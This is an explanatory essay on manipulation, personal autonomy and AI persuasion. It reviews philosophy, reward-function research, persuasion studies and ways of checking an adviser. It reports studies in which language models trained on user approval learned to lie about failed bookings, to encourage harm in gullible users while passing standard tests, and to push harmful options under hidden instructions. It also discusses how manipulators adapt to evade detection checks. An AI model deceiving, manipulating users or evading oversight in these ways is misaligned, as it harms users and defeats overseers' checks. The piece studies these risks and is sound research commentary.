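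The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) explains that on accounts like Frankfurt's, the origin of a person's attitudes makes no difference to whether she governs herself. One could ask whether Joan also approves of her approval, but the same question then arises about that further approval, and so on without end. Frankfurt tried to stop this regress by appealing to a person's "decisive commitments" and later to her satisfaction with her motives, which the Encyclopedia's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* describes as an absence of restlessness or resistance. Joan feels no resistance, and the more skilful the manipulator, the less of it his victim will feel. Frankfurt was willing to accept this, holding that a person can still be responsible for what she does with a whole new character given to her by a manipulator, since none of us chose the influences that formed us.

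John Christman looks instead at how the desire developed. Roughly, it is Joan's own if she would not have resisted the process if she had been paying attention to it, and if nothing was impairing her ability to reflect. If she saw the company's records, with a note of each bad mood it had used, she might well be furious, and the desire would fail the test. But she might also not mind, because she likes the person she has become. Christman can say that the company has impaired her reflection, but to show this he needs some sign of impairment other than her reaching the wrong conclusion.

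Alfred Mele asks whether someone acquired a value in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, and whether she is now able to shed it. This test gives the right answer for Sally, whose values someone replaced overnight, but its implications for Joan are less clear. She was awake and thinking throughout, and with some effort she could probably still go back to writing. A condition designed for reprogramming may therefore fail to exclude ordinary manipulation.

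Both accounts work well for a person whose upbringing left her unable to question what she was taught. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, she would be governed by her "programmers". The entry also objects that an account that simply lists influences such as brainwashing as forbidden is incomplete, because it doesn't explain why those influences undermine self-government and others don't. Some philosophers say that the bad influences make a person's reasoning less sensitive to the reasons there are. Others say that they damage the self-respect or self-trust she needs to have her own point of view, which would fit the hints about Joan's stories.

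A different objection is that a woman who drifted from writing to gaming on her own could have exactly Joan's present state of mind. The two would now make the same choices for the same reasons, so it is strange to say that only one of them governs herself. Some philosophers go further and say that nobody governs herself if causes outside her control fully determine her motives. On their view, manipulation just makes a general problem easy to see. Since nobody creates their desires from nothing, the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* requires only that people be able to assess them critically, which Joan may still be able to do.

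Adding a condition about history does remove the circularity. A later preference counts if it came about in the right way, so we can accept the boy's love of writing as a point in his teacher's favour and reject Joan's love of gaming as a point in the company's. But we must then decide whether the influence was legitimate before we can say whether its result was good. Anyone who hoped to explain the wrong of manipulation entirely by its results now also needs an explanation that doesn't depend on those results.

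### Scoring a system that can change Bob's mind

Builders of AI systems meant to satisfy people's preferences also have to choose a standard. They often describe the system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action *a* in a state *s* and moves to a new state *s′*. A reward function *R(s, a, s′)* scores each step, and the system tries to maximise its total score. The function never changes, as if the person's preferences never changed.

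*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. It adds a variable θ for the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. The reward becomes *R*<sub>θ</sub>*(s, a, s′)*, so the same action can earn different rewards depending on which state of mind is used to evaluate it. Unless the same course of action is best under every state of mind the person could reach, there is no longer a single right answer about what the system should do.

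In one of their examples, a system decides whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores it at +100. If Bob's opinion at each moment counts, the system loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so it is ahead by the third step and does best by keeping him a conspiracy theorist for good. If only his final opinion counts, it does best by converting him even if there is just one step. If his initial opinion counts, the system leaves him alone, which seems right. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system started, it will keep showing him the theories, and will pull him back if he ever loses interest.

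Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two states of mind and no way back from the second. Suppose each moment is judged by the person's opinion at that moment, and the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best available without it. Then a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about. In Joan's case, suppose it takes 30 evenings of gaming to change her, and she still values each of them at only 4. Since she values an evening of writing at 10, she loses 6 an evening, or 180 altogether. After the change she values gaming at 12, so she gains 2 an evening compared with what writing used to be worth to her. Another 90 evenings make up the loss, and every evening after that adds to a net gain. A system that looked only a month ahead would have no reason to start. But short planning creates other problems, since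 clickbait brings rewards immediately and loses people's trust only later.

Judging results by a person's initial opinion doesn't guarantee that the system will leave him as he was. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that counts only his initial opinion will push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

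Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring. One relies on a "privileged" reward function that somebody has chosen as correct, for example by correcting for a person's biases, and so covers both full reflection and a fixed account of welfare. They conclude that all eight either risk undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets the system act only if every state of mind that the person could reach would find the outcome at least as good as if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, this rule prevents the system from doing anything. It would protect Joan from the games company, but it would also stop the boy's teacher, because the boy who prefers gaming has a veto. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story while keeping the same numbers can make an influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone may not identify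 the right standard.

These toy examples assume that the system knows exactly what the person would think in every state of mind. Real systems know less, which makes the problem harder. The paper is still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

### Training models on approval

In the same year, Micah Carroll and another group of researchers tested what happens when a language model learns from its users' approval (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, then repeated the process with more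 users. They wrote about 128,000 opening situations with the help of another model. In some, users wanted encouragement for a bad habit or agreement with their politics. In others, they were wondering whether to try something harmful, or wanted to book a trip with a tool that didn't work.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model reported failed bookings as successful or discouraged users from travelling. It encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted such encouragement. The case most like Joan's involved undecided users. The researchers had arranged for users who took the harmful action to enjoy it and so rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the action.

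The model could also learn to target particular users. In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users' bad habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model. When the researchers had a similar model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

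Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to prevent this, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model steered users away from booking instead, which is harder to notice.

All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance which of them would reward bad behaviour. They admit that the setting with undecided users was unrealistic. So the experiment shows what training on approval can produce if some people approve of the wrong things, but not how many real people do. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was about three times the size of the Llama model. All these models are small and old by today's standards.

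A milder version of the problem soon reached the public. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because it flattered users too much. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Developers now also train models on written descriptions of how to behave, but human ratings are still central.

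### What Claude's users rated highly

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied real users, mostly through 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations. On a test set, more than 95% of their ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

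The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgments aren't true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. They take values to be deep principles that each person has to discover for herself. This is close to judging by full reflection and has the same difficulty, since a transcript seldom shows what someone's deepest values are. So the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, looking for conversations in which Claude confirmed dubious beliefs, passed moral judgment for the user, or made personal decisions for her. Often the user had asked for this. Some people asked whether they were in the wrong, and others asked for a message to a partner and seemed to send it unchanged. Much of this isn't manipulation on most definitions, but it raises the same question about whether the user's approval shows that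 the influence was good for her.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe cases of the three kinds made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software. Users showed signs of having actually adopted a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%. The true figures are probably higher, because people don't always tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice.

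Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had apparently acted against their values, or adopted value judgments that weren't their own, gave much lower ratings than average, while those who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave higher ones.

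The low ratings partly result from the method, because the researchers used expressions of regret as one of the main signs for identifying these cases. Users said things like "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had written for them. They still had a point of view from which the messages looked wrong. Most of those who had come to believe in a conspiracy expressed no regret, though some had ended relationships or lost money because of that belief. A typical phrase in this group was "you've opened my eyes", so judged by their later preferences, Claude had helped them.

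The ratings have other limits. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, a rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. People may like the clear answers and warm support that often come with disempowerment, so the association doesn't prove that they like being disempowered.

Developers usually use people's ratings to train a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to train the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited a disempowering answer, such as a request to "just decide for me", and had Claude produce 32 answers to each. Picking the answers with the highest scores yielded disempowering ones about as often as picking at random. So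 the scores didn't much favour such answers, which users seemed to like, but didn't much discourage them either.

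## Why checks for manipulation can fail against a capable adversary

Since an influencer can shape both what a person wants and what she approves of, it may be better to judge his methods than his results. The patient would ask whether her adviser manipulated her, and if he didn't, she could trust what she now thinks. This works well enough against a clumsy adviser. A capable adversary is an influencer who can predict how she will react and what she will check, and chooses his messages accordingly. He may have no hostility towards her and simply be sure that she ought to have the operation.

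### Telling counsel from manipulation

To check for manipulation, the patient has to know what counts as manipulation. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looked for a definition precise enough to build into an AI system, but concludes in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026) that there may not be one. He wants future systems to counsel people without manipulating them. But people don't fully know what they want, and both counsel and manipulation can change their desires.

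Byrnes thinks our ordinary idea of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of the will, in which a person's desires cause her actions but have no causes themselves. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we trace the action back past Ahmed to Bob, and say that Bob manipulated him. But Ahmed's desires always have causes, including his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. The better an influencer understands those causes, the better he can predict the effect of anything he says, and the less sense he can make of the idea that he is leaving Ahmed to decide for himself.

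We tend to call influence we like "counsel" and influence we dislike "manipulation". Byrnes observes that people who become good at changing what others want usually make full use of the skill, and think of themselves as inspiring or charismatic. So an adviser can sincerely promise never to manipulate anyone and believe he is keeping that promise while manipulating the people he advises every day. Byrnes fears that an AI system could likewise shift a whole society's norms towards its own goal while classing each step as helpful advice.

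Byrnes's account of the will is open to challenge. For philosophers such as Frankfurt and Christman, a person can govern herself even if her desires have causes, as long as she endorses those desires or they developed in the right way. One commenter on Byrnes's post defined deception without mentioning free will, as telling someone falsehoods or half-truths that predictably mislead him into doing what suits the teller. Byrnes replied that he had discussed the will mainly to make readers doubt that a precise definition must exist, and that his review of the definitions people have tried was the more important part of the post. The commenter's definition handles Bob's lie well but doesn't cover influence that leaves a person with only true beliefs.

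One proposal in the review compares a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Max Harms suggested this in 2024 as a stopgap. It penalises every change in values because he couldn't define the difference between good changes and bad ones. Byrnes objected that even a plain fact can change what someone wants. Harms answered that he was concerned with ultimate values, not plans. Under his proposal, the AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, which stops them going there, but it may not tell them harrowing stories about pigs that make them care more about the animals. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the objection, but he still has no idea how to build this distinction into the kind of AI he studies.

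Under Harms's rule, the adviser may correct the patient about the risks of surgery but may not affect how much she values a long life. This would protect her if her view were settled, but she hasn't decided how to weigh a long life against time at home, and any conversation that helps her decide may change her values in the way the rule forbids. Harms admits that the rule would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy. He also makes an exception for stories that keep a person's values where they would otherwise have been, so an adviser whose figures have frightened the patient could work on her feelings and claim to be restoring her values.

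Byrnes is more attracted to the idea that an AI should provide relevant information without aiming at any particular conclusion. But he objects that good teaching does aim at something. To explain a new and counterintuitive point, a teacher has to notice where the pupil is confused and keep trying until the pupil understands. An AI indifferent to what people ended up believing would be little use for the hard questions he most wants help with. One commenter suggested that the AI could aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not for them to accept the conclusion. Another would let it influence beliefs mainly on questions people had asked, and without regard to what they might then do.

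These replies seem the most promising in the discussion. Many teachers already follow the first, marking an essay by how well the student explains an argument, whether or not she agrees with it. But somebody still has to choose which arguments to explain. Another commenter pointed out that someone patiently explaining an idea may also find it hard to know whether it is a truth or a conspiracy theory.

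Limiting how much an AI may change a person's goals doesn't separate advice from manipulation, because good advice can also change them a great deal. A doctor who tells a patient that her tumour is harmless may alter her plans for the next thirty years. Having the AI aim to increase people's power over their own futures, as Jacob Cannell has proposed, isn't enough either. Cannell wrote in reply to Byrnes that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase that power, and that parents face the same dilemma with their children.

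Another commenter proposed that persuading someone is counsel if it is good for her, and manipulation if it is bad for her and good for the persuader. This makes the distinction clearer, but it rules out by definition any manipulation that benefits the person manipulated, and it goes back to judging influence by its results.

Others thought that people could draw the line themselves without a definition. You could tell an AI not to do anything you would consider manipulative, and to ask you about borderline cases. There are also clear cases of acceptable influence, since people knowingly consent to therapy and coaching that will change them. Someone replied that a fair number of them later feel their coach manipulated them. Still, relying on people's judgment is a reasonable answer to the worry that the distinction is hopeless, since we can recognise an outright lie without knowing exactly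 where manipulation begins. A check for outright lies is worth having, but a capable adversary can manipulate people without telling any.

### An honest prosecutor

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can steer a perfectly rational listener without saying anything false. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so she convicts if she thinks the chance of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time.

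The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full outcome honestly. If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. He does better with an investigation that incriminates all the guilty and also three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Total |
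|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Clearing | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, which is just enough, so the judge convicts 60 people. She is right about the 30 guilty and the 40 she acquits, which is 70 in all, exactly as if there had been no investigation. The prosecutor has doubled his convictions compared with revealing the truth, and she has gained nothing. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she convicts when the chances are even. If he incriminated 29 innocent people instead of 30, she would be about 51% sure and he would still get 59 convictions.)

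The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, but this doesn't help her, because an incriminating result really does make guilt as likely as innocence and she has no other evidence. Her rationality limits him only by requiring that her average belief after the investigation equal her belief before it. Here she ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and certain of innocence in the other 40%, which averages to her initial 30%. He can't raise that average, but he can choose how her suspicion is spread across cases. He makes her just suspicious enough to convict in some cases and leaves her with no suspicion in the rest, because suspicion of people she acquits doesn't help him.

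Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor couldn't do better under other rules of communication, including ones that allowed him to lie or withhold information, so 60% is the most he can get from this judge. An influencer may be able to do more against real people, who reason less well than the judge. They also find that closer agreement between the influencer's aims and the listener's can reduce how much information passes between them.

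The adviser is in the prosecutor's position if he chooses the patient's tests. Suppose 30% of patients like her would do better with the operation, and she will agree to it if she thinks she has at least a 50% chance of being one of them. If he orders a scan that is positive for everyone who would benefit and for three in seven of the others, she will agree 60% of the time. She can read the whole report and find nothing wrong with it. If manipulation is trickery, he may not have manipulated her, since she believes nothing false. On Klenk's account, it depends on whether he chose the scan to show her the reasons she has, which she cannot learn from any report.

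Medical journals require researchers to register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone, and drug companies must submit their trial designs to the US Food and Drug Administration in advance. These rules are worth having because they make it harder to hide results. But they would not stop the prosecutor, who already uses a publicly known design and reports the results honestly.

The judge could get more information from him by convicting only when she was 90% sure. His best investigation would then incriminate the 30 guilty people and about 3 innocent ones, and she would be right about 97% of the time. For this to work, she would have to acquit someone she thought 80% likely to be guilty, against her own judgment.

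### When the adviser knows the test

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of advisers manipulate their patients, and that a check flags 80% of the manipulators and 10% of the honest advisers. Of 1,000 advisers, 100 are manipulators and 900 are honest. The check passes 20 manipulators and 810 honest advisers, so an adviser who passes has a 2.4% chance (20 in 830) of being a manipulator. A patient who uses only advisers who pass therefore cuts her risk by about three quarters. A flag is harder to interpret, because the check flags 80 manipulators and 90 honest advisers, so more than half of the flagged advisers are honest.

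Now suppose the manipulators learn what the check looks for and adapt until it flags them no more often than it flags honest advisers. It then passes 90 manipulators and 810 honest advisers. The chance that an adviser who passes is a manipulator is 90 in 900, which is 10% again, so the patient has learned nothing. If she still believes the figure is 2.4%, she is worse off than if she had never heard of the check, because she will trust her adviser more than she should.

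In general, if a share *m* of advisers manipulate, and the check flags a fraction *d* of manipulators and *f* of honest advisers, then the chance that an adviser who passes is a manipulator is

*m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)].

When the check flags manipulators and honest advisers at the same rate (*d* = *f*), the chance that an adviser who passes is a manipulator is *m*, the share of manipulators among all advisers. If *d* falls below *f*, passing raises that chance. This could happen if manipulators studied the check and honest advisers didn't. For example, if *m* is 10% and the check flags 2% of manipulators and 10% of honest advisers, the chance rises to 10.8%. The check's usefulness therefore depends on how far *d* exceeds *f*, and someone who measured *d* on last year's manipulators may not know its value for this year's.

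A check for manipulation can stop working even if nobody tries to beat it. If patients leave the advisers it flags, the manipulators who stay in business will be the ones it misses, and newcomers may copy them without knowing why they succeed. The filter that Williams and colleagues applied to their training data had a similar effect, replacing lies about bookings with subtler steering.

Two commenters on Byrnes's post disagreed about whether this matters if the user can ask the AI about manipulation. One imagined an AI that likes pink ponies. When asked to reveal anything its user might consider manipulative, it admits that it keeps describing futures in a way that makes ponies sound wonderful, and the user can tell it to stop. The other replied that an AI determined to promote ponies might make sure the user never asked, since it would take both the user and the question into account when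 choosing how to act. The first answered that this couldn't happen if the AI wanted to follow instructions more than it wanted ponies. That seems right, but then the user's protection comes from the AI's motives, and asking adds protection only if those motives are already good.

A check can survive adaptation if manipulators find it harder to pass than honest people do. Economists make a similar argument about education, that a degree is evidence of ability only because able people find it easier to get. An adviser can easily learn a frank manner. He would find it much harder to publish the results of every operation he recommends, and hardest if he recommends operations that people don't need.

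### Who checks the checker?

The patient has to use her own judgment to decide whether her adviser has manipulated her, and he may have influenced that judgment. If he has spent months persuading her that doctors who hesitate to operate are cowards, she will take a cautious second opinion as a sign of cowardice. If she asks herself whether she is being fair, she will use the same judgment to answer.

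Asking other people helps only if the adviser hasn't influenced them too. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* describes a central bank whose report helps a firm decide how much to invest. Sometimes the country's leader, rather than the bank, chooses what the report says, and the firm can't tell when this has happened. Similarly, a patient may not know that a second doctor trained under the adviser or depends on him for referrals.

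Suppose a patient consults three doctors, each of whom is wrong about cases like hers 20% of the time. If they err independently, all three will be wrong in only 0.8% of cases, but if two of them take their opinion from the third, all three will be wrong 20% of the time. When the doctors agree, the patient can't tell from their agreement whether their opinions are independent. She could ask someone to find out, but she would then need a reason to trust that person, and so on.

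In ordinary life this regress seldom does much harm, because few manipulators can reach everyone their victim might consult. It becomes more serious when one adviser or one system talks to millions of people. Byrnes considered letting an AI learn from people's judgments about which kinds of influence are good. He doubts that this would be enough, because the AI could gradually shift those judgments and the surrounding culture.

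One way to end the regress is to rely on judgments made before the influencer could affect them. Byrnes notes that we should ideally judge an influence in advance, since someone who has been brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards. One of his commenters develops this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, I should already defer to my future opinions unless I expect to reach them in a bad way, such as by being drunk or gaslit. The commenter calls a change of mind "legitimate" if I would defer to it. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that change legitimate. The patient could apply this test before she meets her adviser, if she could foresee how the meeting would go. But the commenter doesn't say what makes a change legitimate, and if the adviser is a skilled manipulator, the conversation may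 look from the outside just like a good one.

Another commenter described a proposal from the Alignment Research Center for an AI that consults a person's possible future selves. For each action the AI could take, it works out what she would later think of the proposed action, and it goes ahead only if these future selves approve on the whole. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who sees it wants a world full of paperclips. The self who saw it would approve of having been shown it, but most of her other possible selves never saw it and would hate the result, so the AI doesn't show it.

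This prevents an influence from being justified solely by the person it has produced. It also raises the question of how much each possible self should count, and according to the commenter, the proposal acknowledges many such complications. The future selves also need an AI that tells them the truth about what happened, so the patient can't use the method to test an adviser whose honesty is in doubt.

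*Wei Dai's Shortform* suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it good, and that this could take decades. This seems too pessimistic for everyday purposes, since people notice bad arguments without having a theory of good ones. It is more plausible if the adversary can find persuasive arguments that nobody knows how to fault. If he could talk the patient into any conclusion in a calm conversation, then her being convinced by one would be no evidence that the conclusion was true.

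### Checking a claim without trusting the speaker

Some claims are easy to check even when the person making them is much cleverer than the checker and completely untrustworthy. For example, most people would need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone given 83 and 97 can check the answer in a minute, regardless of who found it or why.

In the 1980s computer scientists, among them Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, extended this idea to interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited abilities questions a powerful prover she doesn't trust. In a standard illustration the checker is colour-blind and has two balls that look the same to her. The prover says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she did. He can always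 tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

Even a prover who knows every detail of this test can't adapt to it, because he can pass reliably only if his claim is true. The check on advisers lacked this property. But the method assumes that the claim is precise, that the prover can't predict or influence the coin, and that the checker will complete all 20 rounds whatever he says to her in the meantime. Little of what the patient wants to know about her treatment can be expressed as a claim that this method could test.

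Debate is meant for claims too complicated to check directly. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Suppose the adviser's case for the operation has 1,000 steps, far more than the patient can follow, and a rival adviser says it is mistaken. She asks the adviser what he claims to have established by the middle, and the rival tells her whether the mistake comes before or after that point. They do the same with the disputed half, and after about ten rounds only one step is left, which she judges herself. In an idealised setting, with both sides arguing as well as possible, a judge can settle much harder questions this way than by checking one side's written argument.

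The patient has to be sure that the rival really wants to win, since two surgeons at the same clinic may both prefer to operate. The rival must also be about as skilled as the adviser. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist arguing about why people behave well. The pessimist says that people cooperate because they have similar amounts of power, so each has some chance of catching the other out, and that this will fail between humans and a far more powerful AI. The optimist replies that people also take pride in being honest, even when nobody could catch them. Byrnes says he went back and forth on this for a long time. If the pessimist is right, the patient can't keep a much more capable adviser honest by herself, but a rival as capable as the adviser might do it for her.

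She must also judge the last step correctly. Byrnes warns that an AI whose goal is for people to be pleased with its answer will try to convince them of it, whether or not it is right. He thinks people can certainly be convinced by wrong answers, since experts on AI safety constantly disagree about which plans would work.

A more technical difficulty is obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A debater may give a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The rival has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but he can't say which half of the argument contains the mistake, so the halving can't begin. If each of 1,000 steps has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all are right is only 37%. Yet almost any step the patient checks will be right. She can't just take the rival's word that there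 is a mistake, because a dishonest rival could say the same about a sound argument. And if she rejects every argument of this length, she will reject some good advice. Researchers have since designed forms of debate that avoid the problem under extra assumptions, such as that the conclusion doesn't depend on very small differences in probability.

It may also be impossible to reduce some disputes to a step the judge understands. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, imagines humans who serve ants, as a superintelligent AI might serve us. In one version, the humans find that a fungus is killing the colonies but cannot explain disease to an ant. The ants allow only actions that an ant could recognise, so the humans may lead an infected ant away but not develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. In another version, the humans have more freedom and get satisfaction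 from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters in huge farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants don't know what a farm is. If they allow only actions they can check, they lose help they badly need, but if they allow others, they can't tell medicine from anteater farms. The gap in understanding between a patient and her doctor is much smaller, and a good doctor can usually explain the choice in terms she understands.

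All these methods check claims that are true or false. The patient could use them to find out her chances of surviving surgery, but not how much a year at home is worth to her. An adviser could win every debate about the medical facts fairly and still influence how she weighs those facts.

Independent evidence is less elegant than a proof but more widely available. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that their prosecutor has to control all the evidence. Suppose an independent witness who is right 80% of the time unexpectedly comes forward in each of the 60 cases with an incriminating result. If the judge follows the witness, she gets 48 of those cases right instead of 30. She also correctly acquits the other 40 people, so her overall accuracy rises from 70% to 88%.

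If the prosecutor knows that a witness will testify in every case, he can plan for it. Before the witness testifies, his best investigation leaves the judge 20% sure of guilt in five cases out of six and 80% sure in the sixth. She convicts in the sixth case whatever the witness says, and in the other five only if the witness says "guilty". He gets about 43 convictions per 100 defendants, and she is right 80% of the time, the same as if she had listened only to the witness. She still gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation, but he can't take away what she gains from a source he doesn't control. This assumes that he hasn't influenced the witness too.

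Track records can help in a similar way. Suppose one adviser in ten is a manipulator, and that honest advisers give the right recommendation 90% of the time and manipulators 70% of the time. An honest adviser has a 35% chance of being right ten times in a row, and a manipulator less than 3%. After ten right recommendations, the chance that an adviser is a manipulator has fallen from 10% to about 0.9%. For this to work, somebody must be able to tell which recommendations were right without relying on the opinions of people the adviser may have influenced. In medicine, for example, survival rates are better evidence than patients' gratitude. One patient's survival isn't enough, because nobody knows how she would have done on another treatment, but comparing many similar patients can show which treatment was better.

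A record is also evidence only about decisions like the ones in it. An adviser who manipulates only when he has something to gain may have the same record as one who is always honest. The patient will learn most from cases in which the adviser would have gained from manipulating someone.

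## What studies show about persuasion and its detection

Much of the recent evidence on how easily a skilled influencer can steer people comes from experiments with AI chatbots, which can hold thousands of conversations under controlled conditions. Most of these experiments measure persuasion by comparing people's opinions before and after a conversation. Any change could come from a good argument or a trick. Fewer experiments give the chatbot a hidden aim or count the manipulative tactics it uses.

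The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on persuasion. In one, with 25,982 participants, single AI-written messages shifted opinions on policy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 8 for human-written ones. In another, with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda was slightly less effective than real covert propaganda (21 points compared with 23). In a third, short conversations reduced 2,190 people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still there two months later. Few people would call it manipulation to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory with evidence, but measuring only the change in belief doesn't distinguish this from propaganda.

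### How far a conversation moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), reports the largest experiments on the list. 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. In the average condition, their ratings moved by 9.4 points compared with those of people who had no such conversation. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model.

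Information about the target made the models only slightly more persuasive in these experiments, whereas philosophers imagine a capable adversary who succeeds by knowing his target. Giving the models information about each person, or training them on it, added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1. Telling a model to use facts and evidence helped much more, making it 27% more persuasive than when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

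Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The researchers estimate that a model with all the most persuasive settings would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. That evidence is weak, however, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

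*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI moved political opinions by about 14 points compared with a chat about something neutral. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. An AI held to the debaters' length and speed did no better than the debaters who had practised.

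In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the share they gave by 21 percentage points and professional fundraisers raised it by 7, so the effect extends beyond what people say in surveys. But £1 is much less than most people have at stake in a serious decision.

The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, a follow-up they had not registered in advance. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. There was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. This is reassuring about elections a year away, but less so for the patient choosing between an operation and drugs, because her adviser needs to persuade her only until she has had surgery.

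There are other reasons to expect smaller effects outside experiments. These participants were paid to have the conversation, and most people won't spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot that is trying to change their minds. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread in the real world, or that it works better there than human efforts. AI generates only about 1% of the content that social media users see flagged as misleading. Reaching an audience often costs more than writing the message. People outside experiments also hear competing views and have more to lose by being wrong.

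Whether the models in these trials manipulated anyone depends on the definition. They argued for one side because they had been told to, and used factual claims because such claims are persuasive. On Klenk's account, this makes them like the politician who gives voters good arguments only to win votes. On Noggle's account, it matters more that some of the claims were false, as does whether the models can be said to have known they were false.

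### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied a situation closer to the patient's. They asked 233 people to imagine a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work, and to rate four solutions. The researchers had designed one solution to be best and the other three harmful. Each person then discussed the problem with GPT-4o and rated the solutions again. Some people got a version meant to serve the user, and others got one secretly instructed to push a harmful option.

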